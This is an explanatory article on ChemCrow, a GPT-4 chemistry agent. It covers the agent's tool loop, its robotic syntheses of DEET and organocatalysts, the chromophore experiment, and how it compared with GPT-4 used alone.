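# ChemCrow: the design and demonstrated capabilities of a tool-using chemistry agent

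## How ChemCrow works

ChemCrow is a chemistry assistant that researchers in Switzerland and the United States built in 2023 around GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year. A language model is a program trained to continue text, and on its own it can only write. ChemCrow gives the model software tools, which it calls by name with a text input and whose output it then reads. A user types a request in ordinary English, such as a question about a reaction or an instruction to plan a synthesis. The model picks a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it gives an answer. A language model running in such a loop is called an agent, and ChemCrow was one of the first agents for chemistry. It is named after crows because they use tools well, as Philippe Schwaller explained in EPFL's *An AI leap into chemical synthesis*.

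Andres M. Bran and Sam Cox contributed equally. Bran was a doctoral student in Schwaller's group at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. Cox worked with Andrew White, who held posts at the University of Rochester and at FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. These four posted the first preprint on 11 April 2023, with 13 tools and 12 example tasks. Oliver Schilter and Carlo Baldassari became authors later, as the project was connected to a robotic laboratory at IBM Research. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 8 May 2024, with 14 tasks and a stated total of 18 tools.

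### The problem it addressed

Chemists write down molecules in several ways. A systematic name follows the rules of IUPAC, the international union that standardises chemical naming. A SMILES string represents the structure as a line of text. Ethanol is `CCO`, which stands for two carbons and an oxygen; the hydrogens are implicit. An equals sign marks a double bond and parentheses mark a branch, so the ester isoamyl acetate is `CC(=O)OCCC(C)C`. Most people start from a name, but most chemistry software takes SMILES as input.

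Converting one into the other follows fixed rules, but a single wrong character gives a different molecule or none at all. GPT-4 could not do it reliably in 2023. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) attribute this failure and the failure to multiply 12,345 by 98,765 to the same cause. The model predicts the next piece of text, and a likely-looking string of digits or atoms may not be correct.

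Programs already existed for doing the conversion exactly, for predicting reactions and for retrosynthesis, which means planning a synthesis backwards from the target molecule to starting materials that a laboratory can buy. But each program ran in its own environment and took time to learn, and many experimental chemists lacked the computing skills to combine them. ChemCrow leaves the chemistry to these programs as far as possible and uses GPT-4 to operate them. In EPFL's announcement, Bran compared the system to a human expert with a calculator and some databases.

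### The loop

Before the user's question reaches GPT-4, ChemCrow wraps it in a longer prompt. This lists the name of every tool, what the tool is good for, and what its input and output look like. It also prescribes a format. From there, a run goes as follows:

1. The model writes a *Thought*, a sentence or two on where the task stands and what to do next.
2. It writes *Action* and the name of a tool, then *Action Input* and the text that the tool should receive.
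3. Text generation pauses. An ordinary program reads those two lines and tries to run the tool on the input.
4. The program adds the result to the text under the heading *Observation* and hands everything back to the model.
5. The model writes another Thought, and the cycle repeats until it writes a *Final Answer* instead of an Action.

ChemCrow uses GPT-4 without retraining it. Adding a tool takes a function and a plain-English description, so the toolset could grow between the preprint and the published paper.

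ChemCrow's Thought–Action–Observation format comes from ReAct (short for "reasoning" and "acting"), a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. The design also draws on MRKL, a modular architecture that Ehud Karpas and colleagues described the same year, which combines a language model with outside knowledge sources and programs for exact reasoning. ChemCrow's notebooks still store the agent in a variable called `mrkl`. LangChain, an open-source framework for building applications on language models, provided standard ways to call a model, register tools and pass results between them. Bran and Cox's team added the choice of chemistry tools, the code that connects them and the descriptions GPT-4 uses to decide when to call each one.

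The team ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature sets how much chance enters the choice of each next piece of text, and at 0.1 the model nearly always takes the most likely continuation, though runs can still differ. A later version of the preprint *ChemCrow* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) reports five runs of a single task, which was to predict what an alkyne, a molecule with a triple bond, turns into over two different palladium catalysts and then explain the difference. The reaction tool gave the right products in all five runs, but in two of them GPT-4 misread the second product, an alkane, as a *trans*-alkene, which would have a double bond, and then explained a difference between the catalysts that did not exist. The text string for that product contained no equals sign, which would have marked a double bond.

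### The tools

Bran and colleagues sort ChemCrow's tools into general, molecule, safety and reaction tools. When judging an answer, it also helps to group the tools by how they produce their output. Some look up stored records, some calculate using fixed rules, and some make predictions using models trained on examples.

| Group | Lookup | Calculation or fixed rules | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
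| General | WebSearch | Python REPL | LitSearch |
| Molecule | Name2SMILES, Name2CAS, SMILES2Price, PatentCheck | SMILES2Weight, Similarity, FuncGroups, ModifyMol | |
| Safety | ControlledChemicalCheck, ExplosiveCheck | | SafetySummary |
| Reaction | | NameRXN | ReactionPredict, ReactionPlanner, ReactionExecute |

The table lists 18 tools. It does not include Human, which asks the user a question and waits for a reply. The methods section of the published paper does include it, for a total of 19, and a log of one robotic synthesis also begins by loading 19 tools, but the abstract gives the number as 18. Bran and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have left Human out of the count because it is not really chemistry software, but this is a guess. The count in the first preprint was also inexact, since one printed example calls a calculator that is missing from the preprint's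 list of 13 tools.

**Lookups.** Name2SMILES converts chemical names to SMILES strings, which GPT-4 could not do. It searches the catalogue of Chemspace, a marketplace for chemicals, then PubChem, a public database. If both fail, it uses OPSIN, a program that parses systematic names by rule. Name2CAS finds a molecule's CAS number, a registry number that is a good search term because it identifies a substance unambiguously. Lookups fail when a record is missing or wrong, and the failure is often easy to see because nothing comes back. PatentCheck's errors are harder to notice. It checks a molecule against a Bloom filter, a compressed representation of a long list that occasionally reports a match for something that was never on the list.

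**Calculations.** SMILES2Weight calculates molecular weight with RDKit, the standard open-source chemistry library. Similarity compares two molecules by breaking each into a set of small fragments around its atoms. The score is the number of shared fragments divided by the total number of distinct fragments, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the two sets. It ranges from 0 for no shared fragments to 1 for identical sets. ModifyMol proposes a close relative of a molecule by applying a list of 50 well-established reactions. These tools give the same output for the same input. They mislead only when the model gives them the wrong molecule or uses the result to judge something it does not measure.

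ChemCrow's ReactionPredict tool predicts the product of a reaction by calling a service from IBM Research. The service uses the Molecular Transformer, a network trained on recorded reactions to translate the SMILES of the starting materials into the SMILES of a product. The tool is useful because it can handle a pair of molecules that no database lists together. However, its wrong predictions also look like valid SMILES, so the error can't be detected from the string alone.

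ReactionPlanner runs the same kind of network in reverse. The network proposes molecules that could be used to make the target, then molecules that could be used to make those, while a search algorithm chooses among the branches. Another trained model converts the chosen route into actions for a machine, with quantities, solvents and temperatures, and a language model rewrites the actions as readable English. In the first preprint, the plan for the cholesterol drug atorvastatin has a single step, which removes one protecting group from an otherwise finished, commercially available compound. This meets the definition of successful retrosynthesis, but it is much less than most people would imagine on hearing that an AI had planned the synthesis of atorvastatin.

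ReactionExecute carries out syntheses on RoboRXN, IBM's cloud-connected robotic synthesis platform. It obtains a plan, translates it into instructions for the robot, and runs its own small language-model loop to correct any steps the robot rejects. It then asks the user for permission to start. ChemCrow ran four syntheses this way.

**Literature search.** LitSearch uses paper-qa, a package White wrote. It converts the question and passages from scientific papers into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. It picks the passages closest to the question, has a language model summarise each one with the question in view, and adds the summaries and their references to the prompt for the answer. Either the retrieval or the summary can fail, so an answer can cite a real paper and still misreport it.

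LitSearch, SafetySummary, ReactionPlanner and ReactionExecute all use a language model internally. Their output is therefore less certain to be correct than that of ChemCrow's other tools, and a molecular weight deserves more trust than a summary of safety data.

The model can also misuse good tools. In the first preprint, Bran and colleagues asked whether it is cheaper to make atorvastatin or to buy it. The price tool returned 9 dollars for the precursor, 63 for a solvent and 19 for an acid, a total of 91 dollars, and 6 dollars for atorvastatin. GPT-4 concluded that buying was cheaper. But the atorvastatin price was for one milligram, while the other prices were for whole packages, including 250 milligrams of the precursor. Bran and colleagues presented this as an example of the system's limits, since the model had compared prices without comparing amounts.

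### A worked example: one boiling point

The notebooks from the ChemCrow experiments are on GitHub in *ChemCrow-runs*, a repository under the account of White's laboratory (ur-whitelab). One of the shorter logs shows the whole mechanism. The user asks for the boiling point of the reaction product of isoamyl acetate and ethanol, and tells the agent to predict the product, then look up its boiling point in Celsius by CAS number.

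The run starts with a failure. The first observation reads "Invalid or incomplete response", which means that the surrounding program could not use what GPT-4 had written. The log does not preserve the rejected text. The program passed the error back as if it were a tool's result, and the model's second attempt kept to the format. Five calls followed. (The log has older names for two of the tools, RXNPredict and MOL2CAS.)

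| Tool | Input | Output | Source of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name2SMILES | isoamyl acetate | `CC(=O)OCCC(C)C` | lookup |
| Name2SMILES | ethanol | `CCO` | lookup |
| ReactionPredict | both strings, joined by a dot | `CC(C)CCO` | trained predictor |
| Name2CAS | `CC(C)CCO` | 123-51-3 | lookup |
| WebSearch | boiling point of CAS 123-51-3 in Celsius | 130 °C | web search |

GPT-4 then gave 130 °C as its final answer, and a last step rewrote the run as a few paragraphs of prose.

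The two structures, predicted product, registry number and temperature in that answer all came from tools. The user supplied the overall plan, and GPT-4 decided how to carry it out. It identified that the names had to be converted to SMILES first, joined the two strings with a dot, passed each output to the next call and stopped at the right point.

The answer is also incomplete because of an error in the third row. When an alcohol reacts with an ester, it can replace the alcohol part of the ester, which gives two products, here isoamyl alcohol and ethyl acetate. ReactionPredict returned only the alcohol. Counting carbons would have revealed the omission, since the reactants have nine (seven in the ester, two in ethanol) and the predicted product has five. In its next Thought, however, ChemCrow noted only that the predicted product was available and moved on to its CAS number. Its final answer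 of 130 °C is a sound boiling point for isoamyl alcohol but covers only one of the two products. Given the same prompt, GPT-4 without tools named both products and mentioned that the reaction needs an acid catalyst.

A chatbot with a search engine could have found the 130 °C value if someone had told it which compound to search for. It could not have done the steps in the middle of the table, where software computes a structure that becomes the next query. A fixed script could have made the same five calls in the same order, more cheaply and identically every time, so it would be the better choice for a thousand questions of the same form.

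The agent's advantage appears when a run does not go as expected. In another of the logs from ur-whitelab, GPT-4 gave a SMILES string for nitroglycerin to a safety tool that accepts only CAS numbers. The tool returned a request for a valid number, and the model looked one up and tried again, without anyone having programmed those steps. The drawback of this flexibility is that checks such as a carbon count are not programmed either, so whether one takes place depends on what the model happens to write in its next Thought.

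### The software after the paper

In June 2023, the team released a reduced version of ChemCrow in a public code repository, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the code. According to the notice on the package's download page, PyPI's *ChemCrow*, the package lacks some of the paper's tools because of restrictions on the services behind them, and it will not reproduce the paper's results. An earlier version of the notice also cited "dual-use concern", the worry that the tools could be used for harm. Users can run substitute reaction tools on their own hardware instead of relying on IBM's service, according to the instructions reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Chemcrow*. The same record dates the last code change to December 2024, and the example in the instructions still uses the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Because the current package differs from the system in the paper, the logs are better evidence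 of what the original did.

On 1 May 2025 FutureHouse opened a web platform with four scientific agents. In *FutureHouse Platform*, White and Rodriques (2025) introduced one of them, Phoenix, as their deployment of ChemCrow. They said it could, among other things, work out whether a compound is cheaper to buy or to make. They labelled it experimental and cautioned that they had tested it less thoroughly than the other three agents and that it might make more mistakes.

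The FutureHouse founders launched a company, Edison Scientific, in November 2025 (Rodriques and White 2025, *Announcing Edison Scientific*). It now runs the agents, and Phoenix has been renamed Molecules, though the web address of the user guide, Edison Scientific's *Best Practices for Interacting with Edison Molecules*, still contains the old name. That December, Caldas Ramos and Cox, who was one of ChemCrow's two lead authors, presented the renamed agent in *Molecules* (2025). They described it as building on ChemCrow, with more than 30 tools and a different retrosynthesis planner, AiZynthFinder. The agent scored 60.2% on a benchmark of specialised chemistry tasks, against 43.7% for ether0, a model that the developers had trained for those tasks.

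In the demonstration, Molecules had to work out whether it was cheaper to make ten grams of caffeine or buy them, the same question ChemCrow had failed on in 2023 with a different compound. Molecules calculated how much of each ingredient the reaction would need, assumed a yield of 70% when the literature search found no definite figure, and priced the packages accordingly. The prompt had reminded it to account for the reaction's proportions, so the demonstration does not show whether it would have done so unasked.

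The agent was still in service in mid-2026. Edison Labs' *Agents* listed a Molecules version dated 8 April 2026 as current and its predecessor as retired on the same day. The new version's list of integrations adds web search and code execution, both of which ChemCrow had in 2023. *Performance of our Platform Agents* (Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's specialised agents, including its molecule-design agent, Molecules, as central to Kosmos, a system that plans and runs whole research projects.

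## What ChemCrow made in the laboratory, and how much of it was autonomous

Bran and colleagues write in the abstract of the published paper that ChemCrow "autonomously planned and executed" four syntheses. The products were the insect repellent DEET and three organocatalysts, which are small metal-free organic molecules that speed up reactions. All four were known compounds. The abstract also says that the agent "guided the discovery" of a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light at characteristic wavelengths.

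Chemists who build agents use the word "autonomous" loosely. Ramos, Collison and White (2024), in *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, describe autonomous agents as language models with a broader set of tools for interacting with their surroundings. ChemCrow meets that definition no matter how much its users help it. But most readers will probably take "autonomously executed a synthesis" to mean that nobody had to help. To check whether ChemCrow was autonomous in that stronger sense, the table below splits a synthesis into steps, using the two robotic runs in ur-whitelab's repository.

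| Step | DEET | Takemoto's catalyst |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | GPT-4, from a web search | User |
| Finding a route | IBM's planner | IBM's planner |
| Writing the procedure | IBM's planner | IBM's planner |
| Correcting it for the robot | ChemCrow's correction loop | Correction loop, with a rule typed by the user |
| Approving the launch | User | User |
| Supplying the chemicals | Laboratory | Laboratory |
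| Running the reaction | RoboRXN | RoboRXN |
| Analysing the product | Outside the agent's run | Outside the agent's run |

### The insect repellent run

The user's one-line prompt asked ChemCrow to plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent. GPT-4 searched the web for a common insect repellent molecule, and the search tool returned a single word, DEET. GPT-4 then looked up DEET's SMILES string and sent it to the reaction planner. IBM's service found 16 routes, but the planner selected one before GPT-4 received any results, so GPT-4 never compared them.

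The selected plan had one reaction. The steps were to add diethylamine drop by drop to 3-methylbenzoyl chloride, stir for 24 hours at 25 °C, concentrate the mixture, and purify and store the product. This reaction is a standard way to make amides such as DEET.

After a safety check, GPT-4 called ReactionExecute and gave it only the SMILES string. The tool requested a procedure again instead of using the text GPT-4 had just read. RoboRXN had no instruction for purification, so the correction loop deleted that step. The tool then prompted the user to confirm the launch, and the user typed "yes". The log contains no final list of steps at that point, so it is unclear what the user could check before agreeing.

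The robot worked through the remaining steps, and the tool returned the message "Synthesis procedure completed!" GPT-4's reply to the user wrongly described the DEET as concentrated and purified. The deletion had happened inside the tool, so GPT-4 was still relying on the earlier plan. The completion message meant only that the robot had finished its steps. GPT-4 received no measurement of the product, so it could not distinguish a successful reaction from a failed one.

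### Takemoto's catalyst and the correction loop

The user gave ChemCrow the full chemical name of Takemoto's catalyst. GPT-4 made only two tool calls, one to get the SMILES string and one to ReactionExecute to carry out the synthesis. ReactionExecute itself obtained 30 routes, selected one and requested a procedure for it.

RoboRXN did not recognise one of the ingredients, a diamine. The program printed "User action required", and the user typed a general rule: if the robot does not have an ingredient, add "(THF)" to its name and change the units to millilitres. THF is a common solvent, and the rule makes sense only to someone who knows how the laboratory stores its chemicals. According to the supplement by Bran and colleagues, the two reactants came as solutions in THF at one mole per litre. One millilitre contains one millimole, so 0.3 ml contains the required 0.3 mmol.

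The loop then applied the rule to the other reactant without asking the user again. It also raised the solvent volume to at least 15 ml. The user confirmed the launch, and the log ends as the robot starts.

In the published paper, Bran and colleagues say that ChemCrow adapts a procedure until the robot accepts it, "thereby removing the need for human intervention". This fits the corrections in the DEET run, but in the Takemoto run the loop stopped and needed a person who knew the laboratory. They also acknowledge that human operators and chemists heavily review and control any automated platform.

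The loop also checks only whether the robot can carry out the procedure. A separate planning log for Takemoto's catalyst lists 0.2 ml of THF, while the procedure in the supplement uses about 15 ml, roughly 75 times as much. Extra solvent slows a reaction between two molecules because they meet less often. The change probably did little harm here because these two reactants combine readily, but with a slower reaction the same correction could have left most of the starting material unreacted.

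The repository contains no robotic log for either of the other two catalysts, Schreiner's and Ricci's, although the paper's data statement refers readers to it for all of the experiments. It does contain a planning log for Ricci's catalyst, in which the user again named the target. The paper also quotes a more open request, to find a thiourea organocatalyst that accelerates the Diels-Alder reaction (a reaction that forms rings) and then make it. This request would test ChemCrow's choice of target better than the DEET request does, though it already names the class of molecule. Neither of the two robotic logs comes from this request.

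### Evidence that the reactions worked

The supplement by Bran and colleagues gives a procedure and a mass measurement for each product. The measurements come from an instrument that separates the components of a sample and measures their masses as charged particles, so the expected masses are for the molecule plus one proton.

| Product | Amine used | Conditions | Expected mass | Measured mass |
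|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEET | diethylamine | 60 minutes, 25 °C | 192 | 192.14 |
| Schreiner's catalyst | 3,5-bis(trifluoromethyl)aniline | 1 hour, 60 °C | 501 | 501.02 |
| Takemoto's catalyst | *trans*-N,N-dimethylcyclohexane-1,2-diamine | 24 hours, 25 °C | 413 | 413.14 |
| Ricci's catalyst | (1R,2S)-1-amino-2-indanol | 24 hours, 25 °C | 421 | 421.08 |

All four syntheses join an amine to a reactive partner in one step. For the three catalysts, the partner is the same compound, 3,5-bis(trifluoromethyl)phenyl isothiocyanate, which combines with an amine to form a thiourea. The three catalyst syntheses are therefore the same reaction with different amines. They show that ChemCrow could operate the robot, but they are an easy test of synthesis planning.

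The masses are good evidence that the intended products formed, but they do not show how much formed, and the supplement gives no yields. For the catalysts, the sample came straight from the reaction mixture, and the procedures do not include isolating or purifying the product. A matching mass also cannot distinguish molecules with the same atoms arranged differently.

This matters most for Takemoto's catalyst. Chemists use it to make more of one mirror-image form of a product than the other, which requires the catalyst itself to be in a single mirror-image form. The supplement lists the starting diamine as *trans*, which fits both forms. The laboratory may well have used the right one, but a mixture would have given the same mass. Ricci's catalyst was made from an amine whose mirror-image form was specified, and Schreiner's has no mirror-image forms.

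The Takemoto entry also appears to contain an error. The mass of 413.14 fits the neutral molecule, but with an added proton it should be about 414.14. Someone may have recorded the neutral mass by mistake. The amounts for this catalyst and for Schreiner's also contain an error. The supplement lists 3 mmol, but 0.3 ml of a one-molar solution contains 0.3 mmol.

The log and the supplement disagree more seriously about DEET. The plan in the log specifies 0.5 mmol of the acid chloride, no solvent and 24 hours of stirring. The procedure in the supplement specifies 3.2 mmol, 15 ml of dichloromethane and 60 minutes of stirring, followed by extraction with water. The robot's status messages in the log include neither a solvent addition nor an extraction. The mass measurement therefore probably comes from a different run, and neither document shows who wrote the procedure for it. This weakens the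 evidence for autonomy, because DEET is the only product with a log that covers the whole process from the request to the end of the synthesis.

### What the agent contributed

Bran and colleagues concede that a person with access to the same tools could have used them individually "with likely the same result". This seems right, because IBM's models supplied the routes and the procedures, which required most of the chemical knowledge.

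As in the boiling-point example, GPT-4 operated the software. This could be valuable to a chemist who does not program, but the paper does not measure how much time or effort it saved. In the Takemoto run, a script with two commands could have done what GPT-4 did outside ReactionExecute.

The correction loop would have been harder to replace, because it had to turn error messages into changes to a procedure. It also extended a rule written in ordinary English to an ingredient the user had not mentioned.

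Other agents have covered different parts of the laboratory cycle. Bran and colleagues describe a contemporary system, Coscientist, as similar but focused on cloud laboratories, which users operate remotely. He, Lai and colleagues (2026) write in *Democratising real-world drug discovery through agentic AI* that Coscientist can optimise reaction conditions with web search, code and automated experiments. Optimisation uses earlier results to choose the next conditions, and ChemCrow's robotic runs had no such feedback. A later system, Tippy, is supposed to span the whole cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing compounds, but He and colleagues note that its developers have given few details.

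He and colleagues built an agent, ChatInvent, which scientists at AstraZeneca use for molecular design and synthesis planning, but it does not run reactions. The team considered extending ChemCrow but found that its version of LangChain lacked functions they needed. They also had trouble with the ReAct format that ChemCrow uses, because the agent sent tools parameters in the wrong form. Some other errors, in which the software could not interpret the model's output, disappeared when they upgraded to GPT-4o. Many of ChemCrow's logs begin with a similar failure, so this part of its unreliability may have come more from the models of 2023 than from the idea of a chemistry agent.

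### The chromophore

The published paper presents the chromophore as an example of collaboration between humans and AI, and the log in ur-whitelab's repository shows how the work was divided. The user's prompt told ChemCrow to:

- load a given file of chromophores and keep only the measurements in acetonitrile, a solvent
- convert each molecule into a 1,024-bit fingerprint, a list of ones and zeros that records which structural fragments it contains
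- train a random forest on 80% of the data, test it on the other 20% and report the error
- apply the model to a second file of candidates and return the one with a predicted absorption closest to 369 nm
- plan a synthesis of that molecule.

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. The user had already made the scientific decisions in the prompt, which specified this method, the number of trees and even the random seed. GPT-4 wrote the Python code. When training first failed because some wavelengths were missing, GPT-4 removed the incomplete rows and tried again. This was competent work, and it saved the user from writing and debugging the code.

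The full dataset held 20,247 combinations of chromophore and solvent. GPT-4 filtered these for acetonitrile, leaving 2,004. Removing rows with missing values reduced the number somewhat further, so the model was trained on less than a tenth of the data.

The candidates came from a file that already existed when the run began. According to the supplement by Bran and colleagues, the team made the file by applying 50 reaction rules to chemicals available at the robotic facility. They discarded molecules that they found in patents or PubChem and kept those with a predicted route from chemicals in the laboratory. All 35 remaining molecules had passed this novelty filter, so ChemCrow would have picked a "novel" molecule whatever it chose.

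ChemCrow also planned a two-step synthesis, but the second step had an error in place of an ingredient. The supplement describes a synthesis in round-bottom flasks and doesn't mention the robot. This synthesis uses both main building blocks from the agent's first step, adds a third that was missing from the plan, and joins the pieces in the opposite order. The chemists purified the product and confirmed its identity by mass and by nuclear magnetic resonance, which gives information about how the atoms are connected. The evidence for this structure is therefore stronger than for the four products made by the robot.

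The new molecule absorbed most strongly at 336 nm, 33 nm below the target. Both wavelengths are in the ultraviolet. Bran and colleagues describe the result as "approximately the desired property". Whether 33 nm is close depends on how accurate the model was and on what a simpler method would have achieved.

The model's error on the test data was 37 nm. This is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and measured wavelengths:

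RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ(predicted − measured)²]

A miss of 33 nm is about what one would expect from such a model. The chosen molecule was the one among the 35 whose predicted wavelength was closest to 369 nm, but the log does not include that prediction, so its exact error is unknown.

The test error may also understate the model's error on new molecules. A random split often puts closely related dyes in both the training and test data, which makes the test easier. The new chromophore had no close relatives in the training set. Its three nearest neighbours had similarity scores of only 0.385, 0.380 and 0.373 on a scale from 0 to 1.

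Those three neighbours absorb at 347, 351 and 415 nm. As a rough comparison, using the nearest neighbour's wavelength as the prediction would have given 347 nm, an error of 11 nm. The average of all three is 371 nm, almost exactly the target. A random forest also averages over training molecules, so the high value of 415 nm may have helped pull its prediction towards 369 nm, though the log lacks the information to check this.

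One molecule is not enough to show that looking up the nearest neighbour is the better method in general, or that the random forest was useful for choosing among the candidates. The 35 candidates came from a limited stock of chemicals, and many might have absorbed within 33 nm of the target. The supplement gives a measured wavelength only for the one the chemists made. Making several candidates with different predicted wavelengths, including a few chosen at random, would have tested whether the model could distinguish between them.

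The experiment produced a compound that was absent from the databases the team searched, and the chemists determined its structure and the wavelength at which it absorbs light. Calling this a discovery is justified if the word means finding a new compound. The word is harder to justify if it means that ChemCrow found a molecule with a property the user wanted, because the one compound it produced only came close to the target, and the user had designed the search.

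## Whether the tools made GPT-4 a better chemist

Bran and colleagues did not run procedures written by GPT-4 alone on the same robot, so the robotic syntheses had no comparison group. They compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 on written answers instead. A written answer can be better in at least four ways, by having correct chemistry, sound reasoning, a complete response to the task or fluent prose. An answer can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a long synthesis plan that names a reagent at every step looks finished even if it leads to the wrong molecule, and a terse list of quantities may be a correct plan.

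### The published test

Bran and colleagues developed 14 tasks with expert chemists. Many required a synthesis, with targets including aspirin, atorvastatin, the Parkinson's drug safinamide and two of the organocatalysts. Others required the system to propose a new catalyst, explain a mechanism, or predict whether a reaction would work. The tasks also included the boiling-point question from "How ChemCrow works".

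ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 each answered every task. Plain GPT-4 was prompted to act as an expert chemist but had no tools or web access. ChemCrow was instructed to favour its tools over the model's own knowledge.

Four expert chemists graded the answers on correctness of the chemistry, quality of reasoning and degree of task completion, and said which answer they found more satisfying. The paper reports 56 judgements, which matches four chemists grading 14 tasks. However, the supplement lists no scores for one task, about a molecule similar to nitroglycerin, because ChemCrow stopped before finishing. Thirteen scored tasks would make 52 judgements, and the paper does not explain the difference.

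The team tried to hide which system had written each answer by shuffling the order and rewriting ChemCrow's log as a prose summary. They also converted chemical names and SMILES strings into drawings, which was difficult for GPT-4's answers because the names often did not match the reactions in the text. Someone had to decide what GPT-4 had meant before the chemists could grade it, and Bran and colleagues acknowledge that some answers could be interpreted in several ways. The blinding was probably imperfect because ChemCrow's plans included the exact quantities and times that its planner produces.

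The chemists preferred ChemCrow overall, especially on harder tasks and less familiar molecules. They preferred plain GPT-4 on a few easy tasks, such as the syntheses of DEET and paracetamol, where GPT-4 could give a fuller answer from memory. But ChemCrow also made DEET with the robot, so the chemists' preference for a written answer is weak evidence of which system could get the compound made.

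The paper is inconsistent about whether ChemCrow reasoned better than GPT-4 alone. Its results section says the two performed similarly, as expected, since GPT-4 does the reasoning in both. Its conclusion says ChemCrow was better at reasoning as well as at factual accuracy and completeness. The same sentence appears in an earlier preprint by Bran and colleagues, whose results section did report higher scores for ChemCrow on all three measures. The team probably revised the results for publication and left the old conclusion in place. If so, the results section is the better guide, and the tools improved factual accuracy and completeness rather than reasoning.

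### How large was the advantage?

The published paper gives the average scores only in a chart. In the text, Bran and colleagues say that GPT-4 without tools systematically failed to give accurate facts, although it tended to answer in a more fluent and complete style.

The choice of tasks favoured ChemCrow. Bran and colleagues designed them partly to test the use of chemistry tools, and some require looking up data. One task is to find a molecule similar to paracetamol, then its price, then a synthesis if it costs more than 200 dollars or is not for sale. A model without access to a catalogue can only guess the price. Such tasks fairly test whether a chemist would find the system useful, but they are a poor measure of how well GPT-4 understands chemistry. Bran and colleagues list "implicit bias in task selection" among the difficulties of their evaluation.

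The test did not include a third system, GPT-4 with only a web search, so it cannot separate the contribution of the specialised chemistry software from that of being able to look things up.

The 56 judgements are also worth less than 56 independent ones, since four of them concern each pair of answers. If ρ is the correlation between different chemists' grades for the same answer, the effective sample size is roughly

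n = 56 / (1 + 3ρ)

If judgements of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 56 judgements are equivalent to about 22 independent ones. With perfect agreement, they are equivalent to 14. The paper shows 95% confidence intervals for the average scores. If the calculation treated all 56 judgements as independent, those intervals are too narrow for conclusions about chemistry tasks in general.

### The grader that preferred the wrong plan

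Bran and colleagues also used EvaluatorGPT, a separate GPT-4 instance prompted to act as a teacher assessing students, to grade the answers. It rated plain GPT-4's answers above ChemCrow's. The supplement gives the example of planning a synthesis of Takemoto's catalyst.

GPT-4 wrote a six-step plan for making Takemoto's catalyst. It starts from a ring that carries an alcohol group and a dimethylamino group. The plan covers the alcohol with a protecting group and turns the dimethylamino group into something else. It then prepares a second piece, joins the two, and removes the protecting groups, which frees the alcohol. The plan cannot produce the catalyst, because its product has an alcohol group and the catalyst contains no oxygen. It also uses up the dimethylamino group, which is part of the catalyst.

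ChemCrow's plan has one reaction, which is to mix the two ingredients in THF and stir for 24 hours at 25 °C. The robot later ran this reaction.

EvaluatorGPT gave GPT-4 the higher grade, writing that its plan "addresses stereochemistry and protecting group strategies" and shows "a deep understanding of organic synthesis". The human experts had listed the unnecessary protecting groups among the plan's faults, along with a risk that the catalyst would not remain in a single mirror-image form.

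Bran and colleagues infer that a model without the understanding to answer a question also lacks the understanding to grade the answers. They conclude that such a model is unusable as a grader wherever factual accuracy matters. The Takemoto case fits this inference well, since a model that understood the molecule would have detected the problem both when writing the plan and when grading it.

The general rule needs more evidence, however. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing one, and here it would have been enough to look for oxygen in the target. EvaluatorGPT had no reference answer and was instructed to grade only on whether the answer addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was correct, while the human panel scored the chemistry separately. A grader explicitly instructed to check each structure, and given software to do so, might have caught the error.

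Another explanation is that EvaluatorGPT simply gave higher grades to answers that were fluent and looked complete. Bran and colleagues say that it typically based its grades on these qualities. The results don't show whether it lacked the knowledge to judge the answers or rewarded fluency regardless. On the easy tasks that GPT-4 could solve, the chemists often preferred GPT-4 too, so a grader that always chose the more fluent answer would have agreed with them. A better test would use questions that GPT-4 can answer correctly and pair a fluent wrong answer with a clumsy right one.

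In the abstract of an earlier preprint, Bran and colleagues write that GPT-4 as an evaluator could not distinguish plain GPT-4's clearly wrong answers from ChemCrow's. In the results section, they write that EvaluatorGPT rated plain GPT-4 higher than ChemCrow on average. Both descriptions support the conclusion that GPT-4, prompted in this way, was an unreliable judge of chemistry in 2023.

### Running the same task again

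The panel graded one answer per system for each task, so its scores do not measure how much ChemCrow's answers vary from run to run. Only the test with two palladium catalysts, described in "How ChemCrow works", was repeated. The predicted products were correct in all five runs, but GPT-4 misread the second product twice.

Bran and colleagues' summary of the five answers shows another ChemCrow error, which they do not mention. In one of the runs without the misreading, ChemCrow calls the first product a *cis*-alkene. *Cis* and *trans* describe whether two groups are on the same side of a double bond or on opposite sides. This molecule's double bond is at the end of the chain, where the last carbon carries two identical hydrogens, so neither term applies. Textbooks teach that the first catalyst, Lindlar's, produces *cis*-alkenes, which is true for alkynes in the middle of a chain. GPT-4 probably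 repeated this rule without checking it against the structure. At least three of the five explanations therefore contain a mistake.

Five runs are too few to estimate an error rate. For the two misreadings alone, the 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 85%. But the test does show that the errors came from the explanation, which still depended on GPT-4, while the reaction tool made the predictions reliable. This may be why ChemCrow had no advantage on this task in the main evaluation, where plain GPT-4 received 9.9 and 10 out of 10 from the chemists and EvaluatorGPT, and ChemCrow received 9 and 9.5.

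### An independent test

In *ChemToolAgent* (2024), Yu, Baker and colleagues at Ohio State University tested ChemCrow on a much larger set of questions. They ran it with two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared it with the same models without tools.

The tests used two kinds of questions. The specialised ones came from SMolInstruct, a collection of 14 types of task about molecules and reactions, with 50 questions of each type. The general ones resemble exam questions and came from the chemistry parts of three benchmarks: MMLU (high school and college), SciBench (college calculations) and GPQA (graduate level). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the specialised tasks and all three benchmarks.

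| Test | Questions | GPT-4o | ChemCrow with GPT-4o | Claude | ChemCrow with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a reaction's product | 50 | 12 | 72 | 22 | 70 |
| Find the starting materials | 50 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 22 |
| SMILES to molecular formula | 50 | 8 | 88 | 4 | 42 |
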